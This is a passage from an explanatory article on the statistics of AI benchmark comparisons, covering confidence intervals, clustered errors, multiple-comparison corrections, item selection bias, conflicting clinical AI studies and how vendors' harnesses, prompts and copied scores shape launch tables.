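Many charts make the opposite mistake more likely because their error bars extend only one standard error each way. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time. Two of these bars just touch when the gap between the results is 1.41 times the gap's own standard error, which corresponds to a *p*-value of 0.16. Even when there is clear space between the bars, the difference may be due to chance. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo complains that AI companies' charts nearly always use standard errors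 when they have error bars at all, often without a label. Google DeepMind reported one system's accuracy this way. The only report Arawjo found with 95% intervals as error bars came from the evaluation organization METR. A reader who knows that a bar shows one standard error can roughly double its length to get a 95% interval.

### Items that come in groups

All these intervals assume that the items are independent. Suppose A's 200 questions came from 40 customers, five from each. A single error about one customer's product may make all five of those answers wrong.

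Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, allow for this. For each item, subtract the average score from the item's score. Add up these deviations within each group to get *G*₁ for the first group, *G*₂ for the second, and so on. Then

clustered standard error = √(*G*₁² + *G*₂² + …)/*n*

When scores on the items in a group are unrelated, their positive and negative deviations from the mean tend to cancel, and the clustered formula gives about the same standard error as the ordinary one. The standard error grows when the scores rise and fall together, because the deviations then add up to larger sums. For a comparison of two systems, the same calculation uses the difference between their scores on each item.

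With groups of *m* items and a correlation *r* between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.3, A's groups of five multiply the variance by 2.2, which raises the standard error of A's score from 2.5 to 3.7 points. The 200 questions then give the same precision as about 91 independent ones. Miller found real tests on which the clustered standard error was more than three times the ordinary one.

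The correction for clustering needs a reasonable number of groups, because it estimates the variation between groups from the ones in the test. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small grouped tests, clustered intervals were still too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage, and the simulated data were generated from that model's own assumptions.

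### Variation between runs

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes variation between runs of the same system to random sampling of the output, hardware that does not give exactly repeatable results, randomness in the test environment, and the evaluation procedure itself.

Repeating a test helps, but the repetitions are easy to analyse wrongly. If A's vendor runs the 200 questions ten times and treats the answers as 2,000 independent items, the calculated standard error of A's score drops from 2.5 to 0.8 points. But ten answers to the same question are not independent. If A always answers a given question the same way, the extra runs add no information and the true standard error is still 2.5. The right procedure is to average each system's answers to each question, subtract B's average from A's, and calculate the standard error from the 200 differences.

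Another mistake is to use only the variation between runs as the error bar. Wang criticizes the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work in the command line, for doing this. Suppose two systems get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right and never change their answers. The variation between runs is zero, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Anthropic has described some of its error bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", according to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Resampling the answers within each problem captures only the variation between runs. That is enough for a claim about those particular problems, but the error bar for a claim about similar problems must also include the uncertainty from the choice of problems.

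Even the variation between runs is hard to estimate from a few overall scores. In Wang's example of five runs of 100 items, an estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one from the item-level results. Wang also shows how much easier a correct analysis can make it to detect a difference between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, two models in training were 1.7 standard errors apart in a paired comparison with one answer per task. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised this to 3.5.

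### Many comparisons at once

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a single comparison. A vendor that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A launch table that compares a model with several rivals on a dozen tests contains more than 20 comparisons.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of comparisons, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose that A's vendor compares A with four rivals and gets these results:

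| *p*-value | Holm's threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0167 | yes |
| 0.030 | 0.025 | no |
| 0.040 | 0.05 | no, because the procedure has stopped |

Without a correction all four would count as significant, and with Bonferroni's only the first.

In a paper on the statistics library *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) applied Holm's correction to nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, taken from a table in Meta's Llama 3 report. The correction covered all 36 pairs of models, since a ranking implies a claim about every pair. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant, each with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.065: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B's lead of 1.0 over Nemotron-4 340B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead of 1.3 over Llama 3 8B.

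These three apparent ties may reflect the missing item-level results more than any real closeness between the models. Only the average scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. He acknowledges that a paired test could only have found fewer ties. Without Holm's correction, all three leads are significant even on the unpaired test, with *p*-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Wang's rule of thumb is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. By that rule, each lead would be more than three standard errors and would remain significant after Holm's correction.

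Holm's method can also be stricter than necessary when all the comparisons share the same items, because their chance errors are then related. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for this. Testing eight models with five prompts each produces 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. A vendor that names one rival and one test in advance needs no correction. No correction works if the vendor leaves some of its comparisons out of the count, which is a form of selective reporting.

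### Fifty puzzles and 1,500

*WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) tested language models on a word game. The player has 100 guesses to find a secret word, and after each guess learns how close it was in meaning. Seven systems and three people played 50 of the puzzles, and four of the systems played all 1,500.

One of the paper's significance tests shows how readers can check a published *p*-value against the reported scores. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 31 of the 50 puzzles and GPT-4.1 solved 21, and the paper gives a McNemar *p*-value of 0.000015 for the difference. That value is too small to be correct, because the exact *p*-value would be 0.002 even if o4-mini had solved every puzzle GPT-4.1 did plus ten more. The paper reports 29 discordant puzzles, meaning puzzles that only one of the models solved, and with that many the *p*-value would be above 0.05.

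With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 36% of the 50 puzzles, with a Wilson interval of 24% to 50%. On the full 1,500 it solved 18%, which is below that interval. The other three systems' scores on the full set were within the intervals from their 50 puzzles.

A 95% interval will sometimes miss, but this one missed by a wide margin. A system that solves 18% of all the puzzles would solve 18 or more of a random 50 in only about one in 500 such samples. But McDonald and Emami picked these 50 by hand, ten from each of five categories: people, organisms, places, objects and abstract concepts. The chosen puzzles may have suited Qwen 3 better than the rest.

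A vendor of Qwen 3 could have used the 50 puzzles to advertise a 20-point lead over Meta's Llama 4, which solved 16%. An unpaired test gives that lead a *p*-value of about 0.02. On all 1,500 puzzles, Llama 4 again solved 16%, and Qwen 3 led by 2 points.

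## How the choice of questions can decide the winner

The word game had a full set of 1,500 puzzles, so anyone could see that the 50 hand-picked ones gave Qwen 3 too large a lead. There is no complete list of customer-support questions, so somebody has to decide what counts as one and how many of each kind to include, and that decision can determine which system wins.

Suppose that support questions are either about billing or about technical faults. A is 10 points more accurate than B on billing and 10 points less accurate on faults. If a share *w* of the items is about billing, then

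gap = 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 10

With 70% billing questions A leads by 4 points, and with 30% B leads by 4. A larger test makes each of these results more certain. If the systems disagree on 15% of items, as in the earlier example, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Items | A's lead with 70% billing | B's lead with 30% billing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1.3 to 9.3 points | −1.3 to 9.3 points |
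| 2,000 | 2.3 to 5.7 points | 2.3 to 5.7 points |
| 20,000 | 3.5 to 4.5 points | 3.5 to 4.5 points |

With 2,000 items, two honest testers could publish statistically significant results with opposite winners. Both could be right if one was describing a company whose customers mostly ask about billing and the other a company whose customers mostly report faults. Item selection bias is a distortion of the score gap caused by using items that differ from those the claim is about, so nobody can tell whether a test has this bias without knowing the claim.

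A buyer who knows the gap on each kind of question can reweight the result for a different mix. If 40% of the buyer's questions are about billing, the expected gap is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, a 2-point lead for B. This estimate is less precise than one from a fresh sample of 200 questions in the buyer's own proportions. A 200-item test with 70% billing has only 60 items about faults, so the reweighted gap has a margin of error of about 6.2 points either way, compared with 5.4 for the fresh sample. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of question that the vendor left out.

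Microsoft's "Bing It On" campaign, which began in 2012, invited people to compare unlabelled search results from Bing and Google, and its advertisements said that people preferred Bing nearly two to one. Ian Ayres of Yale Law School and colleagues had about 1,000 people take the challenge on Microsoft's website, and reported the results in *Randomized Experiments Assessing the Accuracy of Microsoft's "Bing It On" Challenge* (2013). Overall, 53% preferred Google and 41% preferred Bing. The researchers randomly assigned people to use search terms that Microsoft suggested, popular web searches, or terms of their own. With Microsoft's suggestions the two engines practically tied, while Google won by 16 points or more in the other two groups. Because the assignment was random, the choice of terms probably caused the difference. But even with Microsoft's suggestions, Bing came nowhere near a two-to-one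 lead, so the choice of terms can't fully explain the advertised result.

### How a set of questions comes to favour one system

The vendor's easiest source of realistic questions is its own product's logs, but the product's users are not a random sample of people with questions, and they don't ask it every question they have. A customer who has learned that A handles refunds badly will phone the company instead, so A's logs will contain few refund questions. A test drawn from those logs can therefore favour A even if its questions are realistic.

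Filtering questions by difficulty can distort the comparison more. Suppose that A and B are equally good and each would answer 800 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. Both answer the same 720 correctly and the same 120 incorrectly, and each answers 80 correctly that the other gets wrong. The vendor wants a hard test, so it keeps only the 200 questions that B failed. A scores 40% and B scores zero. If B's answers vary from run to run, it will recover a few points when the vendor runs it again, but the two equal systems will still appear far apart.

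Such a filter can be innocent, because a team that wants hard questions will often test them on whatever model it has. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has a subset called HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 examples that OpenAI chose because leading models did poorly on them. The *Peer Review File* (2026) for the New York University (NYU) study of medical AI discusses whether the study should have used this subset. The researchers had sampled from all of HealthBench, but agreed that the hard subset might show whether specialized clinical tools do comparatively better on questions designed to challenge general models. If they did, part of the reason could be that OpenAI had used general models, not the clinical tools, to pick the questions.

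A vendor can also remove questions after the run. Almost every test contains some faulty items, and removing them is good practice. But suppose that A's vendor checks only the 30 questions that A got wrong. It finds five ambiguous ones, all among B's 10 wins, and deletes them. A's lead grows from 5 points to 7.7, the split of discordant items changes from 20–10 to 20–5, and the exact *p*-value falls from 0.10 to 0.004. Every deletion was justified, but the vendor never looked for equally ambiguous questions among A's 20 wins.

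Choosing questions by a rule that ignores which models answered them correctly avoids this problem. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested AI agents on 750 tasks that involve outside tools such as databases and web services. Each task came with a recorded solution, but the researchers found that 104 of these solutions did not meet the task's requirements. Dropping those tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the order of the models unchanged.

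Finally, a vendor may write questions that resemble its own training data, even without copying any of it. If the same people write the training examples and the test, the two are likely to share topics, phrasing and ideas about what a good answer contains, and B was not trained on any of these.

### Two clinical studies with opposite winners

Two studies from mid-2026 compared general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. The general-purpose models did better in one study, and OpenEvidence did better in the other. In both, some questions came from real clinical work, and practising doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

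*Nature Medicine* published the NYU study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, on June 12, 2026. An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), used only two public tests, with 500 random questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. One reviewer objected that the general models might have seen both tests in training, so the authors added 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's private GPT service during routine care and that had never been public.

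The second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used Real-POCQi, a set of 620 queries that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Feng and colleagues added 187 questions from HealthBench as a check.

| | NYU study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real queries | NYU's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
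| Number of real queries | 100 | 620 |
| Questions from public tests | 500 MedQA, 500 HealthBench | 187 HealthBench |
| Doctors rating answers | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Form of rating | each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | two answers side by side |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |

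In the NYU study, the size of the general models' lead depended heavily on the test. On MedQA, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT 94.2% and Claude 90.2%, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence was only three questions out of 500, well within chance error, so only Gemini and GPT support the claim that general models do better on this test. The groups were much more clearly separated on HealthBench, where GPT scored 88.0, Gemini 79.3 and Claude 77.0, while OpenEvidence scored 62.6 and UpToDate 61.3.

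On the 100 real queries, three of the 12 doctors rated each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Gemini averaged 3.62 out of 4, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, close to the 3.27 for Google's AI search summaries, which the study included for comparison. All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. Two results in the *Peer Review File* may partly explain the clinical tools' lower scores. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, and OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with an average of 2.84. The systems did not differ significantly in how often doctors flagged an answer as harmful or as containing invented facts.

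Real-POCQi instead had a doctor compare answers from two of the four systems for each question and judge which was better, or whether they were about equal, on five criteria. The main result is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over its three rivals. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT. OpenEvidence also led on the other four criteria, by the most on the quality of its sources (38.8 points).

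When two answers are both correct, the slightly more careful one can win the comparison, while on an exam like MedQA both systems would get the mark. A win difference of 24.7 points therefore does not mean that OpenEvidence got 24.7% more questions right. Doctors considered OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT's in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the remaining 40%. The two studies' numbers are on different scales, so only their directions are comparable.

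### What the source of the questions explains

Each study took its real queries from users of one product, and each found that kind of product ahead. This result would be expected if doctors take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programs at a Boston research centre and took part in neither study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model when he wants a second opinion on a tricky case. Most of the sample questions that Feng and colleagues print are short requests for facts or guidelines, such as the size at which a lung nodule counts as a mass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors choosing tools by type of question may have shaped their question set.

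The sampling rules narrowed the set further. Feng and colleagues excluded follow-up questions and requests for translation, summaries or paperwork, which are common uses of a general chatbot. They took 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, regardless of each specialty's share of the traffic, and chose half of them to include information about a patient. The final set includes only the 620 of these 3,600 questions that at least one doctor rated. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but the resulting set differs from a random week of OpenEvidence traffic.

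The real queries in the NYU study came from a GPT service, but Gemini scored slightly higher on them than GPT did. If the source of the queries helped, it seems to have helped general models as a group rather than GPT in particular, perhaps because clinicians had brought the service the sort of question that any general model handles well.

Both studies used questions from HealthBench, so if the source of the questions explained the whole disagreement, their results on those questions should agree. Instead, OpenEvidence trailed every general model by at least 14 points in the NYU study but led in the Real-POCQi study, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 25.3). The studies drew separate samples, but a difference this large between two random samples of the same test would be surprising, so something other than the source of the questions must be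 contributing.

The same result gives a rough estimate of how much OpenEvidence gained from its own users' questions. Its accuracy lead was 24.7 points on those questions and 14.1 on HealthBench, a difference of 10.6. If the two figures are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 23 points. Using its own users' questions may well have enlarged OpenEvidence's lead, but the data are also compatible with no effect. Feng and colleagues take the HealthBench result as evidence that their findings hold beyond OpenEvidence's users. That is reasonable for HealthBench, but the result does not show how OpenEvidence would have done on the NYU queries under their method.

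Differences between model versions explain less than they might seem to. Two of the three general models were newer in the Real-POCQi study, but both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its position relative to OpenEvidence also reversed. OpenEvidence may have improved between February 2026, when NYU last queried it, and June 15, the date of the version Feng and colleagues used. Within the NYU study, the MedQA scores of OpenEvidence and UpToDate are identical in the 2025 and published versions, which suggests that Vishwanath and colleagues kept the clinical tools' answers from autumn 2025 and compared them with answers from newer general models. This probably mattered little, because in the 2025 version, where all the answers dated from within a few months of each other, GPT-5 (96.2%) and Gemini 3 Pro (94.6%) already scored significantly higher than OpenEvidence, although Claude Sonnet 4.5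 (91.4%) did not.

The way doctors judged the answers may account for more. The NYU raters scored each answer alone against a written scale, and nothing indicates they were specialists in the question's topic. The Real-POCQi raters compared two answers to a question from their own specialty. The methods differed even more on HealthBench, where NYU used a panel of language models to check answers against OpenAI's written criteria, while Feng and colleagues again asked doctors which answer was better. A system may meet more of the written criteria and still lose when a specialist compares its answer with a rival's.

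The Real-POCQi raters were also an unusual group. OpenEvidence, which helped plan the data collection, emailed 12,000 doctors and paid those who took part. Only 214 responded and 149 finished, a completion rate of 1.2%. A low completion rate would bias even a blinded comparison if the doctors who took part liked a certain style of answer more than other doctors do, and those willing to answer an email from OpenEvidence might. Feng and colleagues addressed part of this concern by inviting both users and non-users of the tool. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 points among users and 22.6 among non-users. Familiarity may have helped it, but most of the lead remains among non-users. Comparing the two groups cannot reveal a preference they share.

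Feng and colleagues say that they could not determine the reasons for the disagreement, partly because the NYU queries are not public. To find out, the same versions of the same systems would have to answer both sets of real queries, and randomly assigned doctors would have to judge the answers by both methods. The results would show whether the winner changed with the source of the queries or with the method of judging. For now, a hospital choosing between these tools has more reason to ask what its own doctors would use them for than to count the studies favoring each one.

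HealthBench, which OpenAI made, may also favour OpenAI's models. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by 8.7 points on HealthBench but lost to it by 3.2 points on MedQA and narrowly on the NYU queries. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's models had an advantage on OpenAI's questions or criteria, but also if GPT were simply better at the skills HealthBench measures. An advantage for OpenAI would not explain why OpenEvidence did so badly on HealthBench, since Claude and Gemini, which are not OpenAI models, also beat it easily.

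A reviewer of the NYU study pointed out that on NOHARM, a test of whether medical recommendations are safe, a specialized model beat the best general one by a very narrow margin.

### Whether models do better on questions they wrote

Vendors increasingly use language models to write test questions, which makes one possible source of bias easy to study. Researchers can have models from several families write questions, give all the questions to all the models, and see whether each does better on those from its own family. Three studies from 2026 did this:

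| Test | Average difference on own family's items | Largest advantage | Largest disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemVerBench | +2.5 points | GPT-4.1, +10.0 | Gemini, −13.9 |
| BenchBench, computer science in English | −0.6 points | GPT, +2.6 | Claude, −9.1 |
| DynamicMCPBench | +0.5 points | GPT-5.4 mini, +28.2 | MiniMax-M3, −19.0 |

The first two averages are simple means over the models or families in each study. None of the three averages is large, but some individual differences are very large.

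The raw difference between a model family's scores on its own questions and on other families' questions also depends on how hard each set is for everyone. A family that writes unusually hard questions will seem bad at them even if it has no particular weakness there. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *BenchBench*. They had models write about 16,700 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and found that family effects were usually modest.

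*SemVerBench*, the test of software version rules, may be an example. Gemini did significantly worse on its own questions, while all five models from the other two families did better on questions from their own family. If Gemini's questions were harder for everyone, this pattern would appear without favouritism, because they would lower Gemini's score on its own set and the other models' scores on questions from outside their families.

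To remove the effect of difficulty, one can compare a family's results with those of the whole panel of models on the same questions:

own-item advantage = (family − panel, on the family's own items) − (family − panel, on other items)

Zheng and colleagues report enough figures for a rough version of this calculation on their English computer science questions. Claude scored 79.0% on its own questions, where the panel averaged 85.7%, and 88.1% on the others, where the panel averaged about 88.7%. Adjusting for the panel averages shrinks Claude's disadvantage on its own questions from 9.1 points to about 6. Qwen 3, whose questions were the hardest in the set, goes from a disadvantage of 3.1 points to an advantage of about 1. GPT's advantage falls from 2.6 points to about 1. These figures are approximate because the panel averages cover only questions with answers that a program can check.

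The largest differences come from a test by Kamiński and colleagues. Each task begins with an AI agent solving a problem on live systems. The recorded solution defines what other agents have to achieve, and an agent that needs a tool call missing from the recording gets an error. This should favour models that work much like the one that wrote the task, such as others in its family. On average, across 17 models, being from the same family made almost no difference. But GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 71.9% of the tasks its own family had written and 46.4% of the rest. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 52.2% and 24.0%. Differences that large are very unlikely to be chance, even with 17 models to pick from, although those families may have written easier tasks. Kamiński and colleagues also cite research by Yuan and colleagues (2026), which found that models' scores are inflated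 on tests they generated themselves.

These studies are somewhat reassuring for a vendor that has its own model write test questions, since a model does not reliably do better on questions written by its own model family. But they cover only one way a vendor can tilt a test. Nobody in them chose questions for an advertisement, kept the ones a rival had failed, or deleted some after seeing the scores.

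They also spread the writing among several families, which limits the effect of any one of them on the ranking. GLM's scores imply that its family wrote about 15% of the 750 tasks, so the 25.5-point difference raised its overall score by only 3.9 points, from 46.4% to 50.3%. That was still enough to move it from third place to second. If A's vendor writes all 200 questions, no one else's questions dilute the effect.

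## How the competing systems are set up and run

Even when a vendor uses a public test that someone else wrote, it decides how to set up and run each system. Those decisions can change scores by more than the lead the vendor advertises.

In the first week of September 2026, four vendors launched models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 67.4%. Google reported 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. As Marie points out, these scores did not come from one controlled experiment. The vendors tested under different conditions and disclosed only some of them. The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two scores on a test of this size is about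 4 points, and repeated attempts remove only part of that error.

### Tables put together from several experiments

Vendors often run only their own model for a launch table and copy the other scores, even though the table looks like a side-by-side test. Marie reports that Google used other vendors' self-reported scores for the Gemini 3.8 Flash launch unless it noted otherwise. Google DeepMind had followed the same rule for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's public leaderboard.

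Google claims in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that Gemini 3.8 Flash beats most larger frontier models on DeepSWE. The scores behind the claim, reproduced in Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, put it 1.0 point (about one task) ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.3 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, Gemini 3.8 Flash is instead 0.1 points ahead of Opus 5.

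Marie inferred from matching numbers that OpenAI had copied scores too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of 66 command-line tasks, OpenAI listed the same four scores as Anthropic for its rivals and its own older model (55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3), and added Google's score of 19.1 for Gemini. Vellum recorded the same four scores. OpenAI's page has also shown 44.5 instead of 42.0 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says 44.5 comes from the public leaderboard and 42.0 from its own runs.

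Even a single row of a results table can combine scores from three experiments. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing work, OpenAI compared Astra's 64.6% from its own run with 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which matches Anthropic's run. The scores it listed for Opus 5 (30.0%) and Fable 5 (21.4%) match the public leaderboard, while Anthropic's own runs of those two models gave 29.0% and 24.7%. These differences are small next to Astra's 12-point lead, so mixing sources has little effect on this comparison.

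Copying scores is also common outside these four launches. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The reports were drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a popular software library. Developers reran the comparison models in one setup for only 8 of the 40 reports, and copied some or all of the comparison scores for 22. Eight reports included an evaluation by a third party. Language models coded the reports. A script checked that their supporting quotations were real, but no human has checked their judgments. The two main coders agreed well on these particular items. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, and it doesn't show how often vendors of closed models copy scores.

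### One model, several scores

Claude Opus 5 was already on the market when the four new models came out, and several vendors used it as a comparator. Its scores therefore show how much the conditions differed:

| Test | Vendor publishing the scores | Its new model | Opus 5 | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Google | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSWE | Meta | 75.4 | 74.0 | +1.4 |
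| DeepSWE | OpenAI | 74.1 | 73.7 | +0.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Anthropic | 77.9 | 75.4 | +2.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Meta | 66.9 | 68.3 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | OpenAI | 72.6 | 70.2 | +2.4 |
| AutomationBench | Anthropic | 31.4 | 26.9 | +4.5 |
| AutomationBench | Meta | 49.6 | 50.3 | −0.7 |
| AutomationBench | OpenAI | 41.4 | 26.9 | +14.5 |

The three vendors' DeepSWE scores for Opus 5 are nearly the same, as one would expect if they all used the same leaderboard. Their scores for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 computer desktop tasks for agents, differ by up to 7.1 points. That difference is nearly three times the largest lead over Opus 5 that any of the vendors reported on this test.

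The vendors used different versions of OSWorld 2.0. Anthropic ran the August 2026 release of the tasks with later corrections and its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts, which it had reported to the benchmark's creators. It retested Opus 5 under these conditions and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access. It took Opus 5's score from the official leaderboard and stated that the score did not come from Anthropic's modified tasks. According to Marie, Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% into its own table, which was fair only if Google had run Gemini on Anthropic's modified tasks.

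These choices affect how large the gap between models appears. On Meta's developer page for the model, *Muse Spark 1.3*, Muse Spark trails Opus 5 by 1.4 points. With Anthropic's figure for Opus 5, the gap would be 8.5 points.

The numbers above are partial scores. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OSWorld 2.0 divides a task into about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints completed. The binary score counts only tasks completed in full. Meta reports binary scores of 32.0% for Muse Spark and 31.4% for Opus 5, a lead of less than one task. Anthropic reports a binary score of 39.6% for Opus 5.

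On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows made by the software company Zapier, Meta reported a score for Opus 5 that was 23 points higher than Anthropic's, almost double. Meta reported 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reported 19.6%. Marie suspects that the two companies used different versions of the test, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring. Anthropic's figures come from a leaderboard that uses a private set of tasks. If Meta used an easier set, that could explain why both rivals scored higher in its table. The difference doesn't suggest that Meta tried to make its rivals look weak, since it reported higher scores for them.

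In the scores vendors report for their own new models, Muse Spark is 8 points ahead of Astra on AutomationBench. But Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in those vend comparisons, while Muse Spark is slightly behind it. Comparing each model with a shared rival adjusts for differences in difficulty between sets of tasks, but only roughly, because a point on an easy set is not worth the same as a point on a hard one.

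### How much the harness matters

Epoch AI tested how much a score depends on the settings and the harness, the software around the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, it ran one of OpenAI's open-weight models with different prompts and temperatures. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much, so there was no clear effect. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, changing the harness shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and shifted the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15.

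The difference arises because the harness for a multiple-choice test only has to pass on a question and collect the answer. An agent needs tools and may work for hours, so its harness also determines when the agent has to stop and what it keeps when its memory fills up. Marie cites an experiment in which the developers of SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points without changing the model.

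Even the format of the documents can affect a model's score. OfficeQA Pro tests whether a model can find and calculate figures in old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and its Mythos 5 model scored 67.1%. Databricks, which made the test, supplied them as images to Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards, and reported 57.9%. The safeguards may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic says all models do much worse when they have to read the original files. By comparison, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 on this test by only 2.1 points.

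The interface or hosting service used to run a model can also lower its score. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the company's own interface than through the standard one. When Epoch AI tried several hosting services for the same open-weight models, some cut answers short or returned errors. One service did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A vendor can connect directly to its own model and fix such problems quickly, but it may not notice them when testing a rival's model.

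Harness failures can count against the model. On Toolathlon, a test of office and web tasks, the official leaderboard counts a run that produced nothing as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 such runs out of 324. It scored 76.2% on the leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's own test, and Anthropic attributes the difference to the empty runs.

### Prompts, effort and attempts

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave its own model a prompt that the rival models did not have. The test consists of 150 programming tasks, and its grader fails a solution that changes files outside the scope of the request, even if the changes are useful. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such changes, but it reported scores without the instruction, in keeping with the official procedure. OpenAI's prompt told Astra, among other things, to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI disclosed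 the prompt and said that it resembled one in its Codex product and was not optimized for the test. Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of FrontierCode and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. The prompt alone could account for this 0.9-point lead, and only a run without it would show whether it does.

A vendor can end up with a favourable prompt without intending to. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They collected about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 datasets and compared the resulting scores with those reported on a public leaderboard. Most models' reported scores were above the median across prompts, but the default prompts for one family of models put its reported scores near the bottom of the range on three datasets.

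When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave one model its best prompt for each task and left the other five with their defaults, that model rose from fifth place to third. They note that a developer could innocently produce the same effect by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development. A score above the median across prompts is accurate for a customer who uses the recommended prompt, but too optimistic for one who writes their own. All six models were small, and Epoch AI's GPQA result suggests that prompt wording matters less for large reasoning models on simple tests.

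Most recent models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Meta's table compares Muse Spark 1.3 at its "max" setting with version 1.2 at the lower "xhigh". On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that rates models on a scale like the one for chess players, the new version is 139 points ahead. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the test, also rated version 1.3 at "xhigh", where it was 94 points ahead of version 1.2. About a third of the 139-point lead therefore came from the higher setting.

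OpenAI reports a model's best score across effort levels, whereas Anthropic normally reports the score at the highest level. These scores can differ because more effort does not always help. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort because it made more unrequested changes at higher levels. Picking the best of several noisy results also tends to overstate a model's ability slightly.

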